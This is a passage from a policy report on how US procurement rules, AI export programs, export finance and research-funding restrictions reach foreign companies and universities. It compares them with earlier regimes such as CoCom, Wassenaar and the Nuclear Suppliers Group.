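| (a)(1)(B), "Part B" | Agencies may not sign a contract with a company that uses such equipment itself, even in unrelated work | August 2020 |
| (a)(2) | Agencies may still buy services that connect to someone else's network, such as roaming, and equipment that cannot read or redirect users' data | With the bans |
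| (b) | Agencies may not let recipients spend federal loans or grants on the equipment | August 2020 |
| (d) | Agency heads could grant one waiver of up to two years, and the Director of National Intelligence can grant others | With the bans |

Suppose a Vietnamese factory makes door-entry systems for an American company that fits out federal offices. Under the standard contract clause that implements section 889, the American company must write Part A into its order, and the factory must write it into orders to its own suppliers. Any company in the chain that finds a banned component has one business day to report it. A rule that Congress wrote can therefore end up in a contract between two Vietnamese companies, and a Vietnamese court would presumably enforce it like any other term.

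Under Part B, a Kenyan engineering firm that contracts directly with the US government to repair an embassy must state whether it uses the equipment anywhere in its business, including its own office network. It must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means checking the information it already has and does not require an audit. The standard clause does not require contractors to pass Part B down to subcontractors, so the firm's plumber can go on using a Huawei router unless the firm sets stricter terms than the law requires.

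American regulators read the exemption for network connections as covering services that an agency buys, not services that a contractor uses, so it helps the Kenyan firm less than it seems to. A firm in a country where every phone company runs on Huawei equipment might have no way to comply. Aid organisations raised this problem, and in 2020 the Director of National Intelligence gave the US Agency for International Development a temporary waiver.

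Section 889 requires nothing of the Vietnamese or Kenyan government, but it can effectively bind a company, as the Huawei chip rule bound TSMC, if the company's American sales are worth more than the cost of replacing its equipment. The US government spends about $750 billion a year on contracts, but most foreign companies receive none of that money.

### American rules on buying AI

The AI rules in force in 2026 are narrower than section 889. In the defense authorization act of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. Contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon contracts, although they can apparently keep using it elsewhere in their business. The ban is also harder to check than one on equipment such as Huawei routers, which inspectors can find by looking. A developer can retrain DeepSeek's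 public weights and sell the result under another name.

In an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the federal bureaucracy, told civilian agencies to maximise their use of AI developed and produced in the United States. It also barred vendors from training public models on the government's non-public data without consent. In a second memorandum, from December 2025, it told agencies to write "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models. Such contract terms could in principle change what foreign users get, if developers applied them to everyone. However, developers can cheaply give a government customer its own version of a model, so the condition for the Brussels effect is not met.

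In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a stricter clause. It would limit contractors to American AI systems and hold them responsible for the companies that supply their AI. The clause would be much closer to section 889, because a Polish firm that builds on a French model could no longer sell its product to an American contractor for federal work.

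### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department runs it and now calls it the American SI Exports Program. Companies form a consortium and offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for a field such as farming or health care. Commerce designates the packages it considers to be in the national interest. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats then offer these packages to foreign buyers from a "menu".

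A health ministry that orders an AI package to read X-rays also takes on the conditions in the US Commerce Department's call for proposals, published in the Federal Register (2026). Many of these conditions refer to a "country of concern", a category in American law that includes China.

| Part of the package | Commerce's condition | Consequence for the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead company | American, with no foreign parent | Its main supplier answers to American law |
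| Hardware | At least 51% American content normally satisfies Commerce; the consortium must disclose any provider from a country of concern | Some Chinese components may remain |
| AI model | At least 51% American ownership, or open weights that an American company deploys and supports | No Chinese model, even a free one |
| Data, security and applications | No provider that owners from a country of concern control | No Chinese software from the consortium's members |
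| Subcontractors and local partners | The same exclusion | The ministry's usual IT firm cannot take part if Chinese investors hold a majority of it |

These conditions apply to the sellers. The ministry promises nothing about its other purchases and could still rent Huawei's cloud services for another project. It may also be able to keep its own security standards, since Commerce accepts frameworks "appropriate to the target market" as well as American ones. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that handles the program, has the larger aim of basing the next generation of AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values".

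Foreign companies can join a consortium, but Commerce makes it hard for them to provide the most valuable parts. A foreign firm may be the main hardware supplier, or supply its own model, only if it is a "National Champion Enterprise" and the package is for its home country. A French developer could therefore supply its own model in France but not in Senegal, where American companies would want the sale.

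The International Trade Administration (2026) had received 78 applications by July, and on 16 November the Commerce Department designated 33 consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies lead them, several leading more than one, and that selection brings government support but not an export contract. No foreign government seems to have announced the purchase of a designated package yet. The deal that the Commerce Department (2026) signed with Qatar on 23 November covers export licences for up to 300,000 chips, so it is not a sale under the program. On 30 November Commerce began taking applications from groups formed around a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers that the buyer wants. Those applications may produce the first contracts.

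Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If most of the 33 packages are such deals, foreign buyers will get much the same systems as before, but with US diplomatic involvement.

### Loans with conditions

Financing may influence buyers more than the range of products on offer. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the American export credit agency, lends to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees loans from other lenders. It launched an AI initiative on 21 May (EXIM, 2026). The bank can offer insurance or guarantees for short-term purchases such as cloud services, and can lend directly for long projects such as data centres, according to Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing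 US AI exports* (2026). Alper and Nellis reported that the plan involved billions of dollars, and that the Commerce Department would still have to approve licences for sensitive technology.

Buyers can borrow more for technology that Commerce has designated. EXIM has traditionally limited its support to the value of a contract's American content or 85% of the total, whichever is less. On a $100 million system with $60 million of American content, the limit would be $60 million. For designated technology, EXIM now also counts some foreign content. If $20 million of the foreign parts qualified, the limit would rise by a third, to $80 million. The bank's own example also shows an increase of about a third.

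A ministry that is short of money therefore has a good reason to choose a designated package over a cheaper mix of local and Chinese parts. By the test for an effectively binding rule, it is not yet bound, because it is accepting conditions in return for a new benefit and could still refuse. Its position changes once the system is running, because a package that covers all five layers raises both the share of compute that comes from one source (s in the compliance formula) and the time needed to replace it (t). Matthew Rose, who heads government affairs at the data company Snowflake, used this point as a selling argument in the Washington Examiner article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* (2026), writing that "the vendor choice is also a governance choice" and that it becomes nearly impossible to reverse. Snowflake now leads one of the designated consortia.

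In January 2021 the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in poorer countries, agreed to help Ecuador repay Chinese loans early on condition that Ecuador keep Chinese companies out of its telecoms networks. The promised billions do not seem to have arrived. The DFC's recent investments are less explicit about suppliers. In September 2026 it approved finance for Vodafone Ukraine's 5G network, "built increasingly around trusted technology", and bought a stake in WIOCC, a company with more than 40 data centres in Africa, according to The Tribune's *US International Development Finance Corporation announces more than $8 bn in investments*. "Increasingly" suggests that Vodafone Ukraine can phase out untrusted equipment slowly, if the agreement requires it to remove any.

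American policy is also divided over which countries to reward. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, wanted Commerce to give priority to countries that had shown commitment to American economic security. The call for proposals instead favours markets where buyers are still choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A government that is talking to Huawei may therefore get more American attention than one that excluded it years ago.

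### The campaign against Chinese 5G equipment

The United States had already spent years asking other governments to exclude particular suppliers from their mobile networks. American politicians raised concerns about Huawei and ZTE as early as 2012, according to PolicyTracker's *The global campaign against Huawei*, and the State Department later certified countries and companies that avoided Chinese suppliers as having "Clean Networks". *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023) describes how American officials told governments around the world that letting Huawei in was a security risk and that those that did so could expect serious consequences.

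All four of America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) banned Huawei from their 5G networks, according to the World Trade Institute. In late 2020 the State Department said that 26 of the 27 EU member states had joined its Clean Network. But in June 2023 the European Commission found that only ten had used legal powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, more than three years after the EU had recommended it. The American campaign against Huawei achieved much less outside rich countries. Japan also effectively banned the company, but it remains popular in low-income countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is China's Huawei a Threat to U.S. National Security?*

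Britain provides the strongest evidence of American influence, because the same government decided twice whether to allow Huawei in its 5G network. In January 2020 it allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts. In May the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Huawei's access to chips. In July British ministers banned new purchases from the end of that year and told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Their stated reason was that the American restrictions had made Huawei's supply unreliable. Conservative MPs were also pressing for a ban, but the timing suggests that the export rule changed the government's decision after years of diplomatic requests had failed.

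Germany resisted for longer. In 2019 the American ambassador warned that the United States might share less intelligence if Germany used Huawei equipment. The government did not reach an agreement with its phone companies to remove Chinese components until July 2024, and it gave them until the end of 2026 for the core of the network and until 2029 for some systems elsewhere in it. German ministers evidently doubted that Washington would carry out the threat, which corresponds to a low p in the formula.

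The EU may turn the recommendation into law. The Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act in January 2026 after years of frustration with uneven use of the voluntary measures, Euronews (2026) reported. The proposal also covers data centres, cloud services and connected devices. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* describes the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks as mandatory. The bill was still before the legislature in July, and Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) reports that some governments doubt the EU's power to act on what they consider national security. If it passes, the member states that ignored Washington's request for years will have to follow a similar rule that they helped to write.

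### What a public buyer can check

A government that has bought an AI system may find it hard to learn how well the system works. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than 20 published independent audits of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years. Latin American governments alone are known to have adopted 234 algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, carries out audits and so would benefit from more of them, but the count is specific enough for others to check.

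Secrecy takes several forms in the cases they collected. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match citizens' records, but could not get access. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires had to reconstruct a tool for predicting teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta from its published method, and found that contaminated training data had distorted its results. Only a court case established that the city of Buenos Aires had run facial recognition searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on its list of fugitives. Eticas itself audited a child-welfare system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country and found that in practice it detected poverty, but the report was never released.

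Foreign suppliers explain only part of this. Microsoft worked with Salta on the pregnancy tool, but in Telangana and Buenos Aires the local authorities were the obstacle, and in the child-welfare case the auditors had access but the public still learned nothing. A buyer can also test some foreign products without the supplier's help. Researchers in India tested commercial face and speech recognition services and found that they performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. Such tests can measure errors, but a ministry cannot learn from them what data the supplier used or whether it has changed the model since.

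Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the main blame on funders, and no major funder makes independent evaluation a condition of its money. This matters for export finance because the lenders already set conditions on who may supply the parts. Rose promised that a health ministry would find American tools "built to be audited". The call for proposals requires consortia to describe their privacy and security measures to Commerce, but not to give the buyer documents or access for testing. EXIM or the DFC could add that requirement to a loan agreement without changing the program.

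### Buying at home

Some governments are using their own purchasing to reduce their dependence on American AI. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan 2026), an Atlantic Council brief, attributes this partly to the fear that Washington could use an American AI system as a "kill switch" in a diplomatic dispute. The brief was published on 1 June, eleven days before the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. It describes government preference for local AI companies over American ones as still "more a risk than a reality" in early 2026.

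That judgement is fair for AI contracts but not for government purchasing in general. Indian agencies normally may not invite foreign bids for contracts worth less than two billion rupees (a little over $20 million), and they give preference to suppliers with at least 50% local content. India can do this partly because it has not joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. Since January 2026 China has given domestically made products a 20% price advantage in government tenders.

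French agencies must keep particularly sensitive data with cloud providers that meet a state security standard called SecNumCloud, which limits non-European shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together. Google and Microsoft cannot qualify, so they license their technology to French companies that can. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software and met the standard in December 2025. An American court would have trouble ordering S3NS to hand over French data. But S3NS still needs Google's updates and American-designed chips, which the US Commerce Department could restrict.

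## Restrictions on research partnerships

Research grants carry conditions too, and these can affect universities that receive none of the money. Suppose a computing department in Jakarta works with an American university on ways to run language models on cheaper chips. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computing research in the United States, pays for the American side. One of the Jakarta professors also holds a visiting post at Nanjing University in China. None of the American rules mentions the department, and Indonesia had no part in writing them, but the department could still lose its partner and the computers it uses.

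### Showing technology to a foreigner

American export law covers conversations as well as shipments. Under the deemed-export rule, BIS treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. This rule let the June 2026 order reach Anthropic's foreign employees. A release can be a demonstration, an oral briefing or a site visit, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*. The rule exempts people with American permanent residence or protected status, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

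American export-control law also applies abroad. If a university in Jakarta lawfully receives controlled chip-design technology from the United States and a lecturer there shows it to a Chinese doctoral student, this counts as a "deemed re-export" to China. The university may need an American licence to share the technology this way, even on its own campus, and has to know its students' nationalities to find out whether it does.

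Most research is exempt from these rules under a policy that dates from a Reagan administration directive. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that the exemption covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Technology that arises from such research is not controlled if the researchers intend to publish it, even when they work with Chinese colleagues. The Jakarta department can therefore write a paper with the Americans without a licence.

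The exemption covers information but not physical goods, and a university loses it by accepting a contract that bars foreign participants or lets the sponsor approve publications, according to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*. It also covers a project's results but not everything used to produce them. For example, the Americans may need a licence to show an Indonesian colleague unpublished design files lent by a chip company, although the whole team can publish the results.

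The exemption's largest gap is that it protects researchers only from export licensing. A funder can still refuse to pay for a collaboration that export law does not restrict.

### Funders' lists

In July 2026 NSF announced that it would ban its grantees from working on NSF-funded projects with institutions on American restricted-party lists, or with their employees. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* would also bar a project's senior researchers from holding a position at a listed institution or taking research support from one during the grant. The ban draws on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University. Nanjing University is on at least one of them, as Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China* reports. If the Jakarta professor is a senior member of the project, they would have to give up either the visiting post or the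 project.

*Science* magazine described this as a ban on work with nearly all Chinese research institutions. That was too strong in July, when Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities were not on the lists, according to *美國家科學基金新規 可能大範圍衝擊中美學術合作*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. But the lists can change quickly. Later that month the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its own list, which already restricts researchers with Pentagon funding, according to a 2026 newsletter from Canada's University of Regina.

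NSF intended to start the ban in October but has not yet put it into force. Its revised draft keeps the ban and protects attendance at international conferences, according to comments by the American biology federation FASEB (2026). McKenzie (2026) reports in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that research organisations still warn the draft could discourage useful collaboration.

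American universities have good reason to be stricter than the ban requires. They must certify that they comply, and Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) cites the False Claims Act, under which a false certification can cost an institution three times the government's loss. The University of Kentucky reminds staff in *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026) that $37.3 million of NSF money depends on compliance. A compliance officer may therefore prefer to drop the Jakarta project rather than investigate what a visiting post in Nanjing involves.

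Pressure can end research partnerships without any rule. UDN reported that a congressional committee investigated nine joint institutes run by American and Chinese universities, and that eight of them closed.

A much broader proposal from the White House budget office would bar federal grants for collaboration with certain countries or "activities in" them, and would require political appointees to approve any federal research award to a foreign entity, according to the grant-software company Granted AI (2026). The approval requirement would cover Indonesia, which is not on the country list. Congress has blocked the office from finalising the proposal until 11 December 2026 (The Legal 500, *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance*, 2026), and NSF has dropped its plan to adopt the terms early.

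### Sub-grants and shared computers

Foreign laboratories often receive American money through sub-grants from American universities. On 1 May 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped issuing awards that included a sub-grant to any foreign institution. NIH said it had to be able to report "on each dollar spent". The concern was legitimate, because a New York non-profit had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which later failed to hand over laboratory records that NIH requested.

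NIH opened an alternative route for research on human subjects in July 2025 and promised a full replacement for applications due from 25 January 2026 (NIH, 2025). However, the new type of grant accepts applications only from 25 May 2026, according to Seger (2026) in *Washington Update*. Foreign laboratories that did not study human subjects therefore had no normal way to join a new NIH project as sub-grantees for more than a year. Under the new structure, each foreign partner has its own award, linked to the American one, but the American university still files the yearly scientific report (Rutgers University, *New Structure for Foreign Subawards*, 2026).

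A department that loses a research partner can also lose access to the computers it used through that partner. American researchers with time on a national supercomputer can add foreign colleagues as users, but those accounts normally end with the project. The Jakarta department would struggle to replace the computing power, because advanced chips sent to an Indonesian university now need an American licence.

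### Canada and the European Union

Canada's policy is narrower than NSF's planned ban. The federal government publishes a list of sensitive technologies, which includes AI, and a list of just over 100 research organisations in China, Iran and Russia. If a grant application aims to advance a listed technology, no member of the team working under the grant may be affiliated with a listed organisation or receive money or in-kind support from it, and applicants must attest that they comply. The Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* defines an organisation's risk by its links to military, defence or state security bodies. A researcher with a post at a listed university can still win a Canadian grant for work that does not aim to advance a listed technology, such as philosophy.

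The European Union has two approaches. In a May 2024 recommendation, its governments asked universities and funders to assess the risks of each partnership, without singling out any country. The recommendation is not binding and leaves decisions largely to the universities. Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research programme, has specific restrictions on China. The European Commission sets the conditions for taking part, with the approval of a committee of member states. The Commission shut Chinese organisations out of projects close to the market in 2023, and out of most other research, including health, digital technology and civil security, in 2026, according to Science|Business' *Here's how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026). Some calls on subjects such as climate and food remain open, though The Next Web (2026) notes that Chinese partners typically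 have to bring their own money.

The Commission's reasons included a "persistent lack of progress" in talks with China on a cooperation plan, as well as unwanted transfers of intellectual property, according to a draft described in Briefly's *Brussels weighs banning China from major EU research scheme*. A Chinese medical school may therefore have lost access because talks between governments had stalled, whatever its own record.

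| Rules | Who decides | Grounds | What an excluded institution can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce | Security or foreign policy | Ask for removal, which needs a unanimous vote |
| NSF ban (draft) | NSF, using other agencies' lists | Presence on a list | Apply to the agency that keeps the list |
| NIH foreign awards | NIH | Tracking money, for every foreign country | Apply under the new structure |
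| Canadian policy | Federal government | Military or state security links | No formal appeal seems to exist |
| EU recommendation | Universities and funders | Their own assessment of risk | Depends on the university |
| Horizon Europe | Commission, with member states | Location in China or, in some calls, Chinese control | Ask for a review of its eligibility; a court challenge is possible in principle |

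None of these remedies would help the Jakarta department, because it is on no list and so has no listing decision to contest. An American university chose not to renew a project, as universities often do.

### The security case

Governments can cite real cases to support these restrictions. In *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, found that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007. Some had hidden their military ties by claiming to come from institutions that did not exist. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, lists 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran whose activities it says make misappropriation of American-funded research more likely.

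By June 2020 NIH had investigated 189 scientists, and 93% of the cases involved support from China. About 70% of the scientists had failed to disclose a foreign grant and 54% a foreign talent programme, but only 4% had an undisclosed foreign patent. NIH chose whom to investigate, so these figures don't show how common misconduct is among scientists in general. They do suggest that the usual offence among those investigated was concealing money, which a funder needs to know about to judge who else has a claim on the work. Theft of inventions seems to have been much rarer.

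Lists of restricted institutions work poorly against people who conceal their affiliations. A ban on working with a named university stops a professor who declares a post there, but an officer can evade it by inventing an employer. Such bans also don't stop hackers, and the University of Regina newsletter cites reports that groups linked to the Chinese state have targeted research at Canadian universities. The best argument for lists is that universities are bad at judging military risk case by case, and a list is easy to check. NSF weighed the risks and benefits of each project before deciding that this was not enough.

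### What the restrictions cost

In the best-known measurement, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied the investigations that NIH began in 2018. Using the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021, they compared US-based scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, before and after the investigations started.

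In an invented example, if the output of scientists with Chinese partners rose from 100 to 104 while that of the others rose from 100 to 110, the method would estimate a loss of 6 points. Jia and Roberts's team found that the scientists with Chinese partners did fall behind, especially when the calculation took citations into account. The gap was wider in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators. The pandemic makes the result less certain, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, which would have made collaboration harder anyway.

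In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) estimated that tensions between the United States and China cut the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students also became 16% less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme. The researchers found no effect on the average productivity of scientists in China. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Aghion and colleagues (2023) focused on Chinese researchers who already had American co-authors and found that the average quality of their publications fell.

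These results carry over poorly to other countries. Jia and Roberts's team used scientists with partners elsewhere as the comparison group, so their design could not detect harm to partners in Indonesia or Kenya. Suspicion of Chinese scientists also explains part of the American losses, and most other nationalities face less of it. Some countries may have gained, since Flynn and Glennon's team found that the missing doctoral students became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries.

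Losing an American partner is probably worse for a laboratory in a poorer country, though, than it was for the average Chinese one. China can replace American money with its own and has enough scientists to supply new co-authors. A Ugandan clinic that runs on NIH sub-grants has neither advantage. The NIH freeze of 2025 covered every country, so it would be a much better test of this than the earlier investigations, but its effect on publications will take several years to appear.

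### Adopting a foreign funder's rules

Universities outside the United States screen partners against American lists. A week after NSF's announcement, University of Regina's *Newsline Research Security* (2026) advised researchers and institutions with NSF funding to check whether their partners appeared on the American lists. This advice came from a research-security office and doesn't show that the university changed its conduct. But NSF funding is clearly the motive, because the advice applies only to those who receive it.

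American rules on financial conflicts of interest pass all three parts of the test for an effectively binding rule in the case of the University of Oxford. Since 2012, foreign institutions that take NIH money have had to maintain a conflict-of-interest policy that meets an American federal regulation. To stay eligible, Oxford wrote a separate policy for its researchers on NIH grants, and it evidently saw no need for the same rules for its other research.

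Screening partners is harder to confine to one project, because a professor with a post in Nanjing keeps that affiliation on every project. A Regina engineer with both Canadian and American grants must comply with both governments' lists, which only partly overlap. The simplest way to comply is to avoid every institution on either list, including some that Canada has decided not to restrict.

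## Earlier lists drawn up by a few states: arms, nuclear and finance

Long before anyone restricted AI chips, governments were following lists that other governments had written. Three of these systems have run long enough for historians and economists to study their effects: the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, the rules for nuclear exports, and the lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. A small group of states set up each one without a treaty. The systems differ in what outsiders lost by refusing to comply and in how much they changed to avoid that loss.

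### CoCom and the neutral countries

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) grew out of meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950, where the United States and its European allies agreed to keep arms and strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. They signed no treaty, kept the committee secret and at first gave it no official name. Members drew up the lists of controlled goods by consensus, so a single objection could block a change. Each member enforced the lists through its own law. By 1990 CoCom had 17 members, including Japan and Australia.

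Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom, saying that membership would breach their neutrality. Both could make many of the goods that members had stopped selling, so embargoed countries could buy those goods from them unless they adopted the same controls. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) uses American, British, Nordic and CoCom archives to describe how the United States persuaded them to do so.

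In October 1950 Sweden agreed to prevent re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted Sweden to limit exports of its own strategic goods, so it delayed and reduced sales of strategic materials to Swedish buyers. In June 1951 Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior Swedish official, reached an unofficial agreement with the American ambassador that Sweden would avoid selling Swedish-made strategic goods to the Soviet Union if possible.

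Switzerland offered to hold its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at their 1949–50 level. This satisfied Britain and France but not the United States, which blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods. In July 1951 the Swiss agreed to cut these exports further. This Hotz-Linder agreement was oral, so the Swiss parliament had no text to ratify.

Sweden comes close to passing all three parts of the test for an effectively binding rule. It changed its conduct to keep its American supplies, and its narrower offer eight months earlier suggests how far it would have gone under less pressure. The evidence is weakest on motive. Jensen-Eriksen gives fear of American retaliation as the simple explanation but thinks it insufficient, because many officials and industrialists in the neutral countries also saw the Soviet Union as a threat.

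Neutrality still had advantages. The neutral countries kept looser restrictions than CoCom's members, and during the Korean War they supplied roughly half of non-communist countries' exports to the socialist states of Europe. But they had to keep proving that Washington could trust them, and each bargained alone. Denmark, a CoCom member, could join with other small members to block American proposals it disliked. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden got them from NATO countries.

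Finland obtained better terms than its size would suggest. Its officials helped prevent re-exports of Western technology but refused to stop sales of Finnish tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. Western governments treated Finland leniently because strict controls could have damaged its economy and pushed it towards the Soviet bloc. In 1954 and 1958 CoCom took many of the disputed goods off its lists, which removed most of the problem.

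### What CoCom asked of third countries

By the 1980s newly industrialising countries could make some of the controlled goods themselves. CoCom had to stop controlling those goods or bring the new producers into the system, and its members divided up the countries they would approach. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of American export controls, CoCom wanted each country to adopt five elements:

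1. Import certificates and delivery documents, with which a government vouches for a buyer and confirms that the goods arrived.
2. Controls on re-exports of listed goods that came from CoCom countries.
3. Controls on exports of listed goods that the country made itself.
4. Cooperation with checks on buyers before a licence and after shipment.
5. Cooperation on enforcement, including in free-trade zones and at ports where goods change ships.

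The third element was the most intrusive, because it restricted goods that might involve no parts or technology from any CoCom country. Finland had refused it in the 1950s, and Austria still did not accept it in the mid-1980s, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987). Austria controlled re-exports as the original supplier required, but restricted exports of its own goods only to prevent shortages or price swings.

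CoCom itself offered nothing in return, so the rewards came from the United States. Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, which Congress amended in 1985, gave countries with controls comparable to CoCom's some of the easier licensing that members had. American officials promised to grant these benefits in steps as a country put the five elements into practice. In late 1990 there were nine benefits, one of which was not yet in final form.

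| Country | First benefit | Most recent benefit | Number held by late 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 20 June 1986 | 11 July 1989 | 8 |
| Sweden | 17 July 1987 | 17 July 1987 | 3 |
| Finland | 26 August 1987 | 11 July 1989 | 8 |
| Singapore | 21 October 1987 | 21 October 1987 | 2 |
| Austria | 1 December 1987 | 1 March 1988 | 4 |

Switzerland and Finland could re-export most controlled American goods to CoCom countries without American approval. Singapore's two benefits covered only purchases of the least sensitive goods and purchases by its government agencies. The National Academies thought only four kinds of benefit had significant value: the enhanced bulk licence, the permissions to re-export, a broad general licence for goods that CoCom did not review in full, and the planned licence for trade among CoCom members. Neither Sweden nor Singapore had any of these. In 1988 Congress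 widened a similar licence for non-communist countries, which made one of Singapore's benefits almost redundant.

Countries that refused to cooperate risked little from the rest of CoCom. The National Academies found "no real penalty for noncooperation", because most members rarely restricted sales of listed goods to third countries, apart from munitions and goods useful for nuclear, chemical or missile programmes. Many members also lacked the staff to treat one third country differently from another, and some did not want to tell foreign governments how to regulate re-exports. A Singaporean company that could not get an American machine could in principle buy a German or Japanese one.

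The American penalty was more serious. The United States already claimed control over some foreign goods made with American technology, an early form of the foreign direct product rule. The National Academies reported in 1987 that this control mainly affected industrial countries outside CoCom, and named Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Four of the five countries in the table are on that list. Companies in those four countries gained from section 5(k) to the extent that they depended on American technology, regardless of what other CoCom members did.

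South Korea's parliament did vote, in 1989, to ratify the memorandum of understanding that the government had signed with the United States in 1987. A non-member's legislature can therefore vote on an informal committee's requirements, although CoCom had already settled the five elements of the system the Korean legislators voted on. In late 1990, South Korea was still waiting for its first two benefits, while Singapore had held its two for three years.

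It is also hard to say how much South Korea gave up. Because of its hostility to North Korea, it already avoided direct trade with the countries that CoCom embargoed. The agreement mostly added controls on what Korean companies sold elsewhere, and the government may have wanted some of these controls anyway.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with 33 founding members, among them Russia, which had been CoCom's main target. Members agree on common lists of arms and goods with military uses, but each decides on its own exports, and none can veto another's sale.

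Several states outside the groups copy the lists without having a say in them. Israel writes the list of dual-use goods into its own law. Singapore passed its first general law on strategic exports in 2002, while it was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States, and bases its list on those of Wassenaar and the other export control groups. In 2004 a UN Security Council resolution required every state to have export controls, so copying since then has been weaker evidence of pressure.

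The need for consensus now works against the United States. Russia can block additions to the lists, and since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 members have struggled to agree on controls for new technology. This is largely why Washington and its partners adopted matching national controls on quantum and chipmaking equipment in 2024 and exempted one another from them.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

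Nuclear exporters began with a treaty that already covered most of their customers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all their nuclear activities, a system known as full-scope safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and Argentina and Brazil stayed out until the 1990s.

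In 1974 the Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers, drew up a "trigger list" of equipment and materials that they would sell to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspections and promised not to make explosives with them. India exploded a nuclear device that May, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then began meeting in London in 1975. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their first guidelines through the IAEA in 1978. According to the group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, its members then held no regular meetings until 1991.

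The guidelines create no legal duty for buyers. Each supplier applies them through its own export licences, so for a buyer they are terms of sale. Under the 1978 terms, a country outside the treaty that bought one reactor had to admit inspectors to that reactor, but it could still run another plant, secret or home-built, without inspection. The suppliers had discussed requiring full-scope safeguards in the 1970s but failed to agree.

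Some suppliers lost business by demanding full-scope safeguards when others did not. In 1979 Argentina chose a West German reactor over a cheaper Canadian one, largely because Canada insisted on inspections of every Argentine nuclear site. American law imposed a similar condition from 1978, with similar results. Buyers could refuse the strictest supplier's terms as long as another good supplier asked for less.

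The suppliers closed this gap at a meeting in Warsaw in April 1992. They made full-scope safeguards "a necessary condition for all significant, new nuclear exports" to states without nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992). They also adopted controls on about 65 kinds of goods that have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. A British minister told Parliament that 27 countries had taken part (Hansard, 1992).

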